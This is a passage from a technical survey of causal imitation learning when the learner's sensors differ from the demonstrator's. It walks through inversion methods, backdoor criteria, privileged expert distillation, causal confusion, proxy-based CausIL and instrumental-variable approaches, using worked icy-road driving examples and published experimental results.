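A wrong sensor model also gives a wrong rule. If the learner believes the 90% accurate sensor is only 85% accurate, it calculates a braking probability on ice of 1.19. A probability can't exceed 1, so the mistake is easy to detect. If the learner believes the accuracy is 95%, it calculates 0.75, which is wrong but plausible.

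### Fewer readings than states

When the sensor has fewer possible readings than there are states, the equations usually have many solutions. Suppose the road can be icy, wet or dry, and the sensor reads either "slippery" or "dry". It reads "slippery" 90% of the time on ice, 50% on a wet road and 10% on a dry one. In the log, braking coincides with a "slippery" reading in 13.2% of moments and with a "dry" reading in 10.8%, which gives two equations for three unknowns.

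Etesami and Geiger's first algorithm returns the corners of the set of solutions. It sets as many unknowns to zero as there are surplus states, solves for the others, and keeps the result if no value is negative, repeating this for every choice of unknowns to set to zero. Here the two corners give joint probabilities of braking with ice, wet and dry roads of (0.03, 0.21, 0) and (0.135, 0, 0.105), and every weighted average of the two also fits the log. The number of combinations to try grows quickly, reaching 184,756 for each action with 20 states and 10 readings.

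Further knowledge narrows the set. If the learner knows that the road is icy 10% of the time and wet 30%, the probability of braking on ice is between 0.30 and 1. If it also knows that drivers brake at least as readily on ice as on a wet road, the lower limit rises to 0.54. On a dry road, the probability is at most 0.12 either way, so the learner knows what to do there even though it cannot identify the full rule.

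Etesami and Geiger tested this approach in a simulation of the indicator-light case. The demonstrator saw another vehicle's speed and indicator light, while the recording contained only a noisy speed. They used an extra criterion about how the imitator should respond to the light to choose one policy from the set of solutions. If the recorded speed doesn't depend on the light, the equations don't determine that response, so it comes from the criterion and not from the demonstrations.

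### Averaging instead of inverting

Exact solutions can be hard to compute and sensitive to noise, and for continuous states the equations have infinitely many unknowns. So Etesami and Geiger also give approximations based on averages, one for each arrangement of sensors.

| Sensors that match | Approximate policy | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| New agent and demonstrator | Average of p(a\|o_S) over the readings the observer would record | I(A; O_D \| O_S) |
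| Observer and demonstrator | Geometric average of p(a\|o_S) over the readings the observer would have recorded | Average divergence of the new policy from p(a\|o_S) |
| None | An average to estimate p(a\|x), then a geometric average over the states | None given |

The first limit is a conditional mutual information: the information the demonstrator's reading adds about the action once the recorded reading is known. It is zero if the recorded reading determines the demonstrator's reading. A similar average approximates the effects of actions, with an error of at most I(X; Z | A, O_S), the information the state adds about the outcome once the action and the recorded reading are known.

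Averaging can be a poor substitute for inversion. In the icy-road example, the first approximation gives braking probabilities of 0.60 on ice and 0.17 on a dry road, compared with true values of 0.90 and 0.10. Treating each sensor reading as correct would give 0.65 and 0.12, which is closer. The approximation does worse because the sensor noise has already blurred the rule once, and averaging over the same noise blurs it again. Its error is 0.06 nats, which is still within the limit of 0.12.

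In the second arrangement, the log shows what the demonstrator saw, but the new agent has a different sensor. The approximate policy is

π(a|o_T) ∝ exp(Σ p(o_S|o_T) log p(a|o_S))

where the sum runs over the recorded readings. Suppose the log records the true condition of the road and the new car has the 90% accurate sensor. The geometric average then gives braking probabilities of 0.70 after "ice" and 0.11 after "dry", compared with 0.65 and 0.12 for the ordinary average that behaviour cloning would produce. A geometric average gives almost no weight to an action that the demonstrator almost never takes in one of the possible states. If drivers always braked on ice, the new car would brake whenever there was any chance of ice, even after a "dry" reading.

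### The linear case and the highway data

When all the relationships are linear, the learner can correct for the sensor by subtracting the noise's contribution from the covariances. Etesami and Geiger use this to estimate the effects of actions, assuming that the recorded reading is a known, invertible matrix times the state, plus noise with a known covariance.

Suppose the state x has variance 1 and the recorded reading is x plus noise with variance 1. The action is x plus independent variation, also with variance 1, and the outcome is z = a + 2x. Regressing the outcome on the action and the reading gives coefficients of 1.67 and 0.67 instead of 1 and 2. The noisy reading captures only part of the state's effect, and because the action is correlated with the state, the action's coefficient includes some of the rest. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the readings before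 solving the regression equations gives 1 and 2 exactly.

They tested this on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They selected pairs of cars in the same lane, less than 50 metres apart and travelling at at least 80 km/h. The task was to predict how hard the following car would accelerate 1.5 seconds later, given the leading car's acceleration and the follower's state. To create a sensor shift, they multiplied the true state by a random matrix and added Gaussian noise. They trained on up to 20,000 examples and averaged the errors over 20 repetitions.

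The exact method's results varied more between samples than the averaging method's, but were more accurate once the samples were long enough, as expected of a method that removes bias by subtracting noisy quantities. The test concerned the effects of actions rather than imitation, and the method used the exact matrix and noise covariance, which a real user would have to measure.

### Causal diagrams and imitation

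Sometimes the learner knows which variables affect which others, but not the sensors' error rates. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) works out when this knowledge is enough for imitation. In the paper's setting, the learner can base its actions only on recorded variables. It aims to match the distribution of the expert's performance, which it never observes, but need not match each action.

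In the first example, an expert driver responds to a light that the drone recording the traffic can't see. The right action depends on both the recorded traffic and the light, and changing either one alone reverses it. The expert sees both and always scores 1. Given the traffic alone, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so any policy that uses only the recorded traffic scores 0.5 on average, including a perfect copy of p(a|o_S).

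The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The analyst deletes the arrows that leave the action, then looks for a set of recorded variables that blocks every remaining path between the action and the performance. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. A variable of that kind already blocks the path, and conditioning on it or on anything it affects removes the block.

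Zhang and colleagues call this the *π-backdoor criterion* and prove that it is necessary and sufficient. If a suitable set of variables exists, copying the distribution of actions given those variables matches the expert's performance in every model that fits the diagram. If none exists, no policy computed from the recording matches that performance in all of those models. With the hidden light, the path runs from the action back to the light and on to the performance, and no recorded variable blocks it. Copying p(a|o_S) would work if the light affected the action but not the performance.

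Extra inputs can make imitation worse. In one experiment, the recording also showed whether a car on the left was braking. The braking depended on both the hidden light and the weather, and the weather also affected performance. The light and the weather are generally unrelated, but they become related when the left-hand car is braking, because if the light doesn't explain the braking, the weather probably does. The expert's actions therefore carry information about the weather that the imitator's actions don't.

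On data that combined real driving trajectories with an artificial causal model, a policy that ignored the left-hand car matched the expert's distribution of performance almost exactly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.002. For a policy that used all the recorded variables, the difference was 0.29.

Even when the diagram alone rules out imitation, the recorded probabilities can make it possible. Suppose the action affects performance only through a recorded variable s, and the learner can work out how often s occurs after each of two actions. If s occurs in 60% of demonstrations, 40% of the time after the first action and 80% after the second, the learner can match the 60% by choosing each action half of the time. Since s determines the distribution of performance, this also matches the expert's average performance, though the learner may act differently from the expert in individual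 cases.

### Several actions in a row

In a sequence of actions, an early mistake can change the inputs to later ones. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to this case. The test checks each action, from last to first, in a diagram where the imitator already controls all later actions using the inputs chosen for them.

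An action passes if its chosen inputs block the relevant paths, or if it no longer affects performance once the later actions are in place. Under the second condition, the learner can get an early action wrong and still succeed. For example, the expert's first action might depend on a hidden fact that a recorded variable reveals before the second action. If the first action affects performance only through the second, the learner can base the second action on that variable and ignore the effects of its earlier mistake.

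Kumor and colleagues proved that this criterion is also necessary and sufficient, and gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the diagram. They then sampled 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram where a later action could make up for an earlier one, the average gap in performance was 0.04% with their choice of inputs, about the size of the sampling error, and 0.26% with all available inputs. Both gaps are small because the missing information rarely matters in random models. In models built so that it does matter, the imitator scores 0.5 and the expert scores 1.

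The original algorithm becomes impractical for tasks with thousands of steps. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) solves the problem for a short window of steps and reuses the solution throughout the task. This is valid if hidden influences reach back only a limited number of steps and the causal structure stays the same over time.

The experiments test the method on simulated robots navigating mazes. In one task, the expert sees which way a four-legged robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass. Wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the robot. A learner that uses the compass picks up a link between compass readings and turns that holds only under the wind conditions in the demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent. SQIL and IQ-Learn are imitation methods that also learn from the agent's own attempts.

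| Task | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, selected inputs | SQIL, selected inputs | IQ-Learn, selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Robot ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

With all inputs, SQIL and IQ-Learn also scored between 0% and 2.4%. But when the wind followed the same distribution as in the demonstrations, they did about as well as the versions with selected inputs, and sometimes better, because the compass was informative under those conditions. Tests in the source domain would therefore not have revealed the problem. In these tasks, the most important effect of the causal analysis was to remove one misleading sensor, and the analysts gave the method a correct diagram that showed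 which one it was.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a method that handles variables only the expert sees as well as noise that nobody sees. The method uses earlier parts of the trajectory as *instruments*, which are variables that help predict the learner's inputs but are unrelated to the hidden noise in the current action. It outperformed earlier causal imitation methods in the paper's continuous-control tests.

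### Demonstrations without the learner's readings

So far, the learner has had a log and some knowledge that relates its readings to the state. In *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly*, Cai, Ding and colleagues (2021) study demonstrations that contain only the expert's readings, with no known way to translate them into the learner's. For example, a doctor might have made decisions from CT and MRI scans, while the learner must use cheaper devices that didn't exist then. The learner can order a limited number of the expensive scans during training.

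They call this *heterogeneously observable imitation learning*. They assume that the state determines each reading and each reading determines the state, so every expert policy has an exact equivalent in the learner's readings. The problem is then to find the translation. Their method has four steps:

1. Obtain an imperfect auxiliary policy that acts on the expert's type of reading. Run it while recording both types of reading.
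2. Train a classifier on the expert's type of reading to distinguish the demonstrations from these new runs. Its odds give importance weights for the runs.
3. Use the weighted runs as a substitute for demonstrations in the learner's own readings, and reward the learner for behaving like them.
4. When the learner reaches a situation that looks like expert behaviour but is missing from the runs, request the expert's type of reading and use it to correct the reward.

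The first three steps apply importance weighting to state-action pairs. The fourth deals with a lack of overlap, because reweighting the existing runs cannot add states that the auxiliary policy never reaches.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games and five simulated robots, with 20 expert trajectories for each. In the games, the expert saw the screen and the learner saw the 128 bytes of the console's memory. For the robots, the expert and learner received different halves of the measurements. The full method had the best results on six of the eight tasks. When the learner used weights but did not request expert readings, it hardly improved on the auxiliary policy, which suggests that missing states were a bigger problem than wrong frequencies.

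The robot tests go beyond the method's assumptions, since half of the measurements will often not determine the state. Cai and colleagues made sure that ordinary reinforcement learning could reach similar performance with either half. This shows that each half contains enough information for the task, which is a weaker requirement than determining the state.

### Experts that see more than the learner

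Robotics developers often create this mismatch on purpose. They train an expert in a simulator that gives it the full state, which makes learning much easier, and then train a student with realistic sensors to imitate the expert. This is called *privileged expert distillation*.

According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), the student can match the expert exactly if the expert's extra information does not change the expert's action once the student's reading is known. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) explains that if two states look the same to the student but the expert acts differently in them, the student can learn only the average of the expert's actions.

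That average is often a bad policy for someone with the student's information. After an "ice" reading from the 90% accurate sensor, the road is icy 69% of the time. The copy brakes after a random 65% of these readings, so after 24% of them it is on ice and doesn't brake. The driver, who can see the road, makes that mistake after only 7% of them. If skidding is much worse than braking unnecessarily, a car with this sensor should brake after every "ice" reading, even though the driver brakes according to the condition of the road. Tapping the brakes to test the grip might also help, but a driver who can see the ice never demonstrates that.

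Language models have the same problem when the teacher sees a worked solution and the student sees only the question. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined partial answers on which a small model had failed. A teacher with the reference solution recovered a correct answer from 77% of them and the student from 37%, while an unrelated reference gave the teacher no advantage. Under the standard training objective, the best possible student matches the teacher's average over the solutions the teacher might have seen, which can make the student less certain instead of more accurate.

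A teacher with access to the answer can also give advice that doesn't fit what the student has written so far. In tests on 1,000 mathematics examples, *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) found that showing the teacher more of the solution helped most in contexts of 256 to 512 tokens. In longer contexts, it made the teacher up to 9.1% worse than one with a partial view.

The student can instead be trained without the expert, by reinforcement learning on its own readings. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) asked in *To Distill or Decide?* when this is better than imitating the expert. In their theoretical model, each reading identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ and can otherwise be arbitrary. The student acts on its latest L readings.

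If the state changes deterministically, the readings accumulate. Each one narrows down the state, and nothing blurs it again. Song and colleagues proved that the student's loss compared with the expert is then at most of the order

δ + H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the number of steps and S the number of states. If δ is 1%, each extra reading reduces the second term by 72%. If the state changes at random, old readings can become useless. In the extreme case, the student misreads the state with a probability of about δ at every step, whatever its memory, and the difference between its behaviour and the expert's grows in proportion to δH until it reaches a maximum. Reinforcement learning avoids this penalty because it looks for the best action given the readings and doesn't try to reproduce what someone with better information would do.

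Experiments with simulated walking robots followed the same pattern. Without random disturbances, students performed best when the expert labelled situations the students themselves had reached, and this method also took less computing time than reinforcement learning. As Song and colleagues added more noise to the motors, reinforcement learning began to outperform it.

They also found that the expert that performs the task best isn't always the best one to imitate. When the student's motors had a noise level of 0.2, experts trained with more noise produced better students, by a wide margin for a humanoid and a small one for a dog-like robot. An expert trained with more noise tends to act similarly in similar states, so confusing two such states harms the student's performance less. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) had pointed out that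 distillation can fail when the expert's actions differ sharply between states the student can't tell apart.

Mammadov and colleagues' method, RAIL, restricts the expert during its training. RAIL learns a common set of features from paired expert and student readings of the same state, so that both readings give nearly the same features. The expert then learns a policy by reinforcement learning using only those features, and the student applies the same policy to the features of its own readings. The reinforcement learning can't alter the features. When Mammadov and colleagues let it, the features picked up information available only to the expert, and the student's success rate in one task fell from 100% to 28%.

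In that task, the expert knows which of four corners contains the target, and the student has to search for it. The table shows the students' success rates in per cent. The second column gives the rates when the expert labels the situations that the student reaches.

| Task | Cloning | Expert labels student's situations | RAIL | Reinforcement learning without an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right corner | 24 | 38 | 100 | 100 |
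| Cross a grid with a narrow view | 12 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| CollectHealth, with high-dimensional readings | 28 | 84 | 98 | 78 |

The cloned student's 24% in the first task is about what it would achieve by walking to a random corner and never checking another. The unrestricted expert has no reason to search, so it never demonstrates searching. When the students received the expert's readings instead, all the imitation methods matched or came close to the expert, which confirms that the missing information caused the failures.

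Mammadov and colleagues also tested whether RAIL's features contained private information. A small network trained on the features identified the target corner only 25.4% of the time, about as often as chance, but always identified the robot's own position. RAIL needs paired readings from both sensors during training, and the researchers don't prove that the student can always reproduce the resulting policy. RAIL's perfect scores in the first two tasks only match those of reinforcement learning without an expert, so its clearest benefit is in the third task, where learning directly from the student's readings is harder.

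## Imitation from noisy readings of a hidden state

Without the sensor's error rates, a learner can't undo the sensor's noise by solving the equations of the previous section. If the log also omits some of the information the expert used, other inputs might stand in for it, but adding an input can make a cloned policy worse even when it makes predictions on the demonstrations more accurate.

### Causal confusion

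*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose the driver brakes for one second in every ten, and the log has ten images per second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first image of braking and the first image after braking ends, so it matches the driver on 98% of images. A car that follows this rule will never start to brake, because its light comes on only once it is braking. If the dashboard is hidden, the learner has to rely on the view of the road.

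Held-out demonstrations don't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking go together there too. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simulated control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the extra input lowered the prediction error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a video game, in which some policies received the car's past positions.

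| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

To address this, they find out which inputs the expert responds to. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they train a single network on random subsets of the inputs and tell it which inputs are included. They then run the network with different subsets and use a linear regression of total reward on the included inputs to find which inputs help. On two of the control tasks, this found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. They can also identify the inputs by asking the expert what to do in selected situations.

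The search works only if each input is either a cause or a distraction. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the three inputs of one task, the reward fell from −137 to −145. For images, they first had to train another network to compress the screen into 30 or 50 separate features.

Later work found similar problems in other tasks. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which learners misidentified what people wanted even after many comparisons between pairs of behaviours. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trained a robot arm to pass a cube between its grippers while six irrelevant cubes stayed in fixed positions. The paper's causal method succeeded in 82% to 96% of trials across the test conditions.

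### A cause that the log doesn't contain

In the dashboard example, the log contains the true cause of the braking, so the learner only has to discard the light. Bo and Ghassami study logs from which a true cause is missing. Their method, CausIL, divides the state x into a recorded part s, such as speed, and a hidden part u, such as the road's grip. The causal graph has four rules:

- The expert's action depends on the current s and on u one step earlier.
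- The reading o depends only on u one step earlier.
- The hidden part changes depending on its own previous value, the previous s and the previous action.
- The current s depends on the current and previous u, the previous s and the previous action.

The delay reflects how experts often learn about the hidden part. A driver judges grip from how the wheels have just behaved, and a doctor waits for a laboratory result. Below, u is the hidden part one step earlier, o is the reading of u, and s⁻ is the previous recorded state.

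The learner could aim for any of three policies. Each picks the most probable action, but they average the expert's rule over different distributions of the hidden part:

- State-only cloning: p(a|s) = Σᵤ p(a|s,u) p(u|s)
- Cloning with the reading: p(a|s,s⁻,o) = Σᵤ p(a|s,u) p(u|s,s⁻,o)
- Interventional policy: p(a|do(s)) = Σᵤ p(a|s,u) p(u)

The notation do(s) means setting the recorded state to s without regard to the hidden part. CausIL's target, the interventional policy, therefore picks the action the expert would take most often if the recorded state carried no information about u. If the expert's rule is stable, the three policies depend on different parts of the domain.

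| Policy | Sensor model | Dynamics linking s and u | Frequencies of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-only cloning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning with the reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interventional | No | Only through the frequencies of u | Yes |

In the paper's Gaussian example, an expert acts when a weighted sum of s and u exceeds a threshold. All three policies apply the same threshold but replace u with an estimate. State-only cloning uses the average of u given s, cloning with the reading uses the average given both s and o, and the interventional policy uses the overall average. Only the estimate that uses o depends on how noisy the sensor is.

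Now suppose a winter road is icy in 600 of 1,000 moments. Drivers are going fast in 120 of the icy moments and 320 of the dry ones. At high speed, they brake if the road is icy and not otherwise. The sensor is right 90% of the time.

At high speed, the road is icy only 27% of the time (120 out of 440), so state-only cloning doesn't brake. When cloning uses the reading, it brakes after "ice" and not after "dry". The interventional policy always brakes at high speed, because the road is icy 60% of the time overall.

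### Two proxies for the hidden state

The learner never observes u, so it can't calculate p(a|do(s)) directly. Bo and Ghassami adapt *proximal causal inference*, which replaces a hidden common cause with two proxies. Here the proxies are the reading o and the previous recorded state s⁻. In the example, the previous speed divides the fast moments into two groups.

| Previous speed | Fast moments | Icy (hidden) | Braking | "Ice" readings |
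|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 120 | 80 | 67% | 63% |
| Fast | 320 | 40 | 12.5% | 20% |

Braking and "ice" readings are both more common in the first group because ice is more common there. Braking is higher by 54 percentage points and "ice" readings by 43, so each extra point of "ice" readings goes with 1.25 extra points of braking. Over all 1,000 moments, 58% of readings are "ice", which is 38 points more than in the second group. The braking rate at high speed would therefore be 12.5 + 1.25 × 38 = 60% if high speed were as common on ice as on a dry road. This calculation gives the correct interventional probability without using the road's condition or the sensor's accuracy.

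For any number of discrete values, the formula is

p(a|do(s)) = Aₛ Oₛ⁻¹ p_o

The matrix Aₛ contains p(a|s⁻,s), with a row for each action and a column for each previous state. Oₛ contains p(o|s⁻,s), with a row for each reading and the same columns, and p_o lists the overall frequencies of the readings. Let Rₛ be the expert's rule at s, M the sensor model and Hₛ the probabilities of u given s⁻ and s. The formula works because Aₛ = RₛHₛ and Oₛ = MHₛ, so AₛOₛ⁻¹ = RₛM⁻¹. Since p_o is M times the overall frequencies of u, multiplying by it cancels M and leaves the rule averaged over those frequencies.

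The cancellation requires that the previous state affect the action only through s and u. A driver who brakes because the car has just sped up would violate this condition. The reading must also be independent of both recorded states once u is fixed, which would not hold for a wheel-slip sensor that makes more mistakes at high speed. Finally, the method needs overlap, which here means that every recorded state must be possible with every value of u.

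The *rank condition* ensures that the inverse exists. It requires the matrix Oₛ to have rank equal to the number of values of u for every s, so both proxies need at least as many possible values as u. The analyst can merge surplus values to make the matrix square. In the example, the condition fails if the previous speed gives no further information about ice once the current speed is known, because the two groups then have the same share of "ice" readings. The condition holds with a 70% accurate sensor, but the ratio doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, so sampling errors in the shares of readings have twice the effect.

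For continuous variables, a *bridge function* h(o,s) for each action replaces the matrix. For every s⁻, its average over the readings that occur with s⁻ and s must equal p(a|s⁻,s). Its average over all readings is then p(a|do(s)). In the example, the bridge function for braking at high speed is 1.125 after "ice" and −0.125 after "dry", so p(brake|do(high speed)) = 0.58 × 1.125 − 0.42 × 0.125 = 0.60. The function's individual values aren't probabilities, and only their averages are meaningful.

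A condition called *completeness* replaces the rank condition. It requires that the previous state vary enough with u for different functions of u to have different averages. CausIL estimates the bridge by fitting two functions adversarially. One is the candidate bridge, and the other is chosen to pick out combinations of s⁻ and s where the bridge's average error isn't zero. With kernel functions, the solution has a closed form.

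### What ignoring the reading costs

CausIL uses the reading during training, but the finished policy does not. The table shows how often each policy from the winter-road example would match the driver at high speed in different target domains, without retraining.

| Target domain | State-only cloning | Cloning with the reading | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 73% | 90% | 27% |
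| Sensor accuracy falls to 70% | 73% | 70% | 27% |
| Sensor reversed (10% accurate) | 73% | 10% | 27% |
| Speed no longer related to ice | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Speed unrelated to ice, sensor reversed | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Speed unrelated to ice, road icy 20% of the time | 80% | 90% | 20% |

If only the sensor changes, the interventional policy has no advantage over state-only cloning, which also ignores the reading. It does better when the relation between speed and ice changes, for example because a fixed speed limit replaces the drivers' own caution. Its 27% in the first three rows doesn't change with the sensor, but it is a poor result, because the policy brakes as if ice were as common at high speed as at other speeds, whereas drivers in those domains mostly go fast on dry roads.

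In the last row, the road is icy less often, and the interventional policy learned from the source is wrong 80% of the time. Bo and Ghassami acknowledge this dependence and prove that the interventional probability of an action changes by no more than the sum of the absolute changes in the frequencies of u. They also point out that the dynamics can change without changing those frequencies. But in their graph the expert's actions affect u, so a learner that treats patients differently from the expert could change how common severe illness is.

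If the sensor is stable, we can use unlabelled target readings to correct for new frequencies. In the last row, 26% of readings are "ice", so the earlier calculation gives 12.5 + 1.25 × 6 = 20% as the new interventional probability of braking. But with a stable sensor, a policy that uses the reading is already right 90% of the time.

Using the reading is also better when the sensor has changed and the learner can measure the change. A reversed sensor is as informative as the original, and a short test on known surfaces would show that the car should now brake after "dry". Even without such a test, a policy that brakes after "ice" beats the interventional policy in the fourth domain as long as the sensor's accuracy stays above 60%. The interventional policy is most useful when the sensor may have changed drastically, nobody can test it, the recorded state is related to the hidden one in a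 new way, and the hidden state is about as common as before.

### CausIL's two experiments

Bo and Ghassami first tested CausIL on simulated data in which the recorded state, hidden state, reading and action each had four possible values. They trained on 100 to 1,000 examples and tested on 1,000, with shifts in the sensor or the dynamics. Each action that differed from the expert's scored 2, and each match scored 0. CausIL's score stayed nearly constant, while changes in the dynamics clearly worsened state-only cloning and changes in the sensor worsened cloning with the reading.

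By one of Bo and Ghassami's propositions, cloning minimises this score among policies with the same inputs when nothing shifts and data are unlimited. State-only cloning still does so when only the sensor changes. In those cases, CausIL can therefore beat state-only cloning only by handling limited data better.

The simulation's published parameters also make the constant score less informative. The expert's rule gives the hidden state ten times the weight of the recorded state, so the action always equals the hidden state. The parameters treat the four hidden states alike, so they are equally common in the long run. Every action therefore has an interventional probability of 25% in every recorded state, and all four actions tie in CausIL's target. A policy that always chooses the same action would match the expert about a quarter of the time under any shift that leaves the four states equally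 common. A policy that copies the reading would match the expert 60% of the time if the sensor didn't change.

The other experiment used hourly intensive-care records from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019. The recorded state was vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the hidden state was the blood lactate level, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The records don't include treatments, so Bo and Ghassami simulated the clinicians' actions with a fixed rule that chose one of three levels of circulatory support from the current vital signs and the previous lactate level. They also simulated the noisy lactate readings.

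They changed the sensor by reversing the signs of its parameters in the test data, so readings that had indicated high lactate now indicated low lactate. They changed the population by restricting the test set to patients in the top 10% for lactate who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care. Cloning with the reading got much worse when the sensor changed, and both cloning methods had larger and more variable errors when the population changed. CausIL had lower errors and remained stable.

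The population test changes how often each hidden state occurs, which is the one kind of shift that CausIL's target isn't designed to withstand, so the invariance argument can't explain the good result. One possible explanation is that lactate had only two categories in this experiment. The interventional policy always takes the action that suits the more common category. If that category was high lactate, the policy would have an advantage on a test set of patients with high lactate.

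The simulated actions depended only on the current vital signs and the previous lactate level, and the simulated readings depended only on lactate, so both independence conditions were true by construction. Because the experiment used real vital signs, it does test whether the previous state is informative enough as a proxy, but it provides no evidence that real clinicians' decisions satisfy the conditions.

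### Older states as instruments

In CausIL, the expert responds to the hidden state. Other methods deal with hidden disturbances that alter the expert's actions without the expert intending it. Suppose a pilot always corrects a drone's sideways position in full, moving it one metre left when it is one metre too far right. A lasting wind that has already pushed the drone off course adds the same push to the next recorded movement.

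If the wind's push and the drone's position before the wind began are independent and both have variance 1, cloning learns a correction of only half a metre per metre. The wind makes the drone's position and the error in its movement rise and fall together, so the learned correction combines the pilot's rule with part of the wind's effect.

An instrumental variable of the kind mentioned in the previous section solves this. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so higher prices can appear to increase sales. Fuel costs affect prices but not demand, so price changes due to fuel costs reveal the real effect of price on sales. For the drone, the position before the wind began is a suitable instrument. The ratio of its covariance with the recorded movement (−1) to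 its covariance with the current position (1) gives the pilot's true correction of −1.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) introduced DoubIL and ResiduIL, two imitation algorithms that use past states as instruments. Both use the state just before the current one, which is a valid instrument only if each disturbance affects no more than two consecutive actions. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025), Zeng, Nie and colleagues found that performance fell considerably when disturbances affected three actions. An older state can still be valid in that case, but using one requires knowing how far back to go.

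Zeng and colleagues test the candidates in turn, starting with the most recent:

1. Fit a function of the current state so that the remaining error in the action averages zero for every value of the candidate.
2. Test whether the error is statistically independent of the candidate.
3. Accept the candidate if the test finds no dependence, and otherwise try an older state.

The error passes the test when the instrument is valid, because it then contains only noise. With an invalid instrument, the average error can still be zero, but other features of the error's distribution, such as its spread, usually vary with the candidate. In linear models with Gaussian noise, however, zero correlation implies independence, so every candidate passes. The linear version of the method therefore needs some non-Gaussian noise. The method also accepts a candidate whenever the test fails to detect dependence,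 so it can accept an invalid instrument when the dataset is small.

Shao and colleagues allow for both disturbances and facts that only the expert knows. In their pricing example, airline experts know about seasonal demand, which is not in the log, while unpredictable operating costs add noise to the prices. The learner needs to respond to the season but ignore the noise. Their method, DML-IL, uses the history up to k steps ago as the instrument. It trains a model to generate the next k steps from that history, then fits a policy to the generated histories and actions. The policy takes the whole history as input because past events contain clues about the season.

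They prove that the loss in performance compared with the expert is at most

T²(cεν + 2δ)

where T is the number of steps, ε the learning error and c a measure of how strongly the noise disturbs the task. The factor ν grows as the instrument becomes weaker, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history fails to reveal. A longer-lasting disturbance requires an older instrument, which increases ν.

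The experiments used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, on the pricing task and three simulated robots. Cloning failed even with the full history as input, because the history doesn't remove the noise. In the pricing task, DML-IL's advantage over ResiduIL almost disappeared when disturbances lasted 20 steps, because events from 20 steps earlier were of little use for predicting current demand.

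DML-IL requires noise to be added to the action and the user to know an upper limit on how long the noise lasts. Shao and colleagues note that data generally can't confirm this limit. They also warn that the method doesn't suit many healthcare problems, where hidden influences typically have non-linear effects.

### Continuous control

Tagor and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the noise, but they require the correct causal diagram. Their robots have 35 or 89 input measurements, and each task lasts up to 2,000 steps. The humanoid task leaves out a vibration sensor affected by earth tremors, just as the earlier ant example left out a compass affected by wind.

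They prove that inputs chosen from a short window of steps satisfy the graphical criterion for the full task, if the window covers every influence and the causal structure doesn't change. They used windows of ten steps for the ant and two for the humanoid. In the large ant maze, windows of one to ten steps worked well, but most methods did much worse with no past steps or with 100.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot can match the expert. Removing the compass doesn't give the learner the ant's heading, so the method relies on position, joint angles and velocities being informative enough. In the large humanoid maze, the results are too uncertain to rank the methods, because each learner made only 100 attempts and the success rates have standard errors of up to 2.7 points.

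| Approach | Main assumptions | Role of the past or the doubtful sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out inputs | The log contains the true causes, and the learner can test policies | The learner keeps an input only if it helps |
| CausIL | Two informative proxies, and stable frequencies of the hidden state | The reading helps in training, but the policy ignores it |
| Instrument chosen by a test | Additive noise of limited duration, non-Gaussian in linear models | An older state separates the expert's rule from the noise |
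| DML-IL | Additive noise with a known limit on its duration | Older history is the instrument, and the policy uses the whole history |
| Windowed causal diagram | A correct diagram, and influences that span few steps | The policy leaves out the misleading sensor |

A road's grip fits some of these assumptions better than others. The driver responds to it deliberately, so treating it as noise would remove a reason for braking that the learner should copy. Grip can also stay the same for many kilometres. DML-IL could treat grip as the expert's private information and infer it from how the car has been moving, but a car with different tyres would move differently on the same ice. CausIL doesn't rely on the relation between grip and the car's motion, but as a result it chooses the same action at a given speed on icy and dry roads.

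## Shift caused by the learner's own actions

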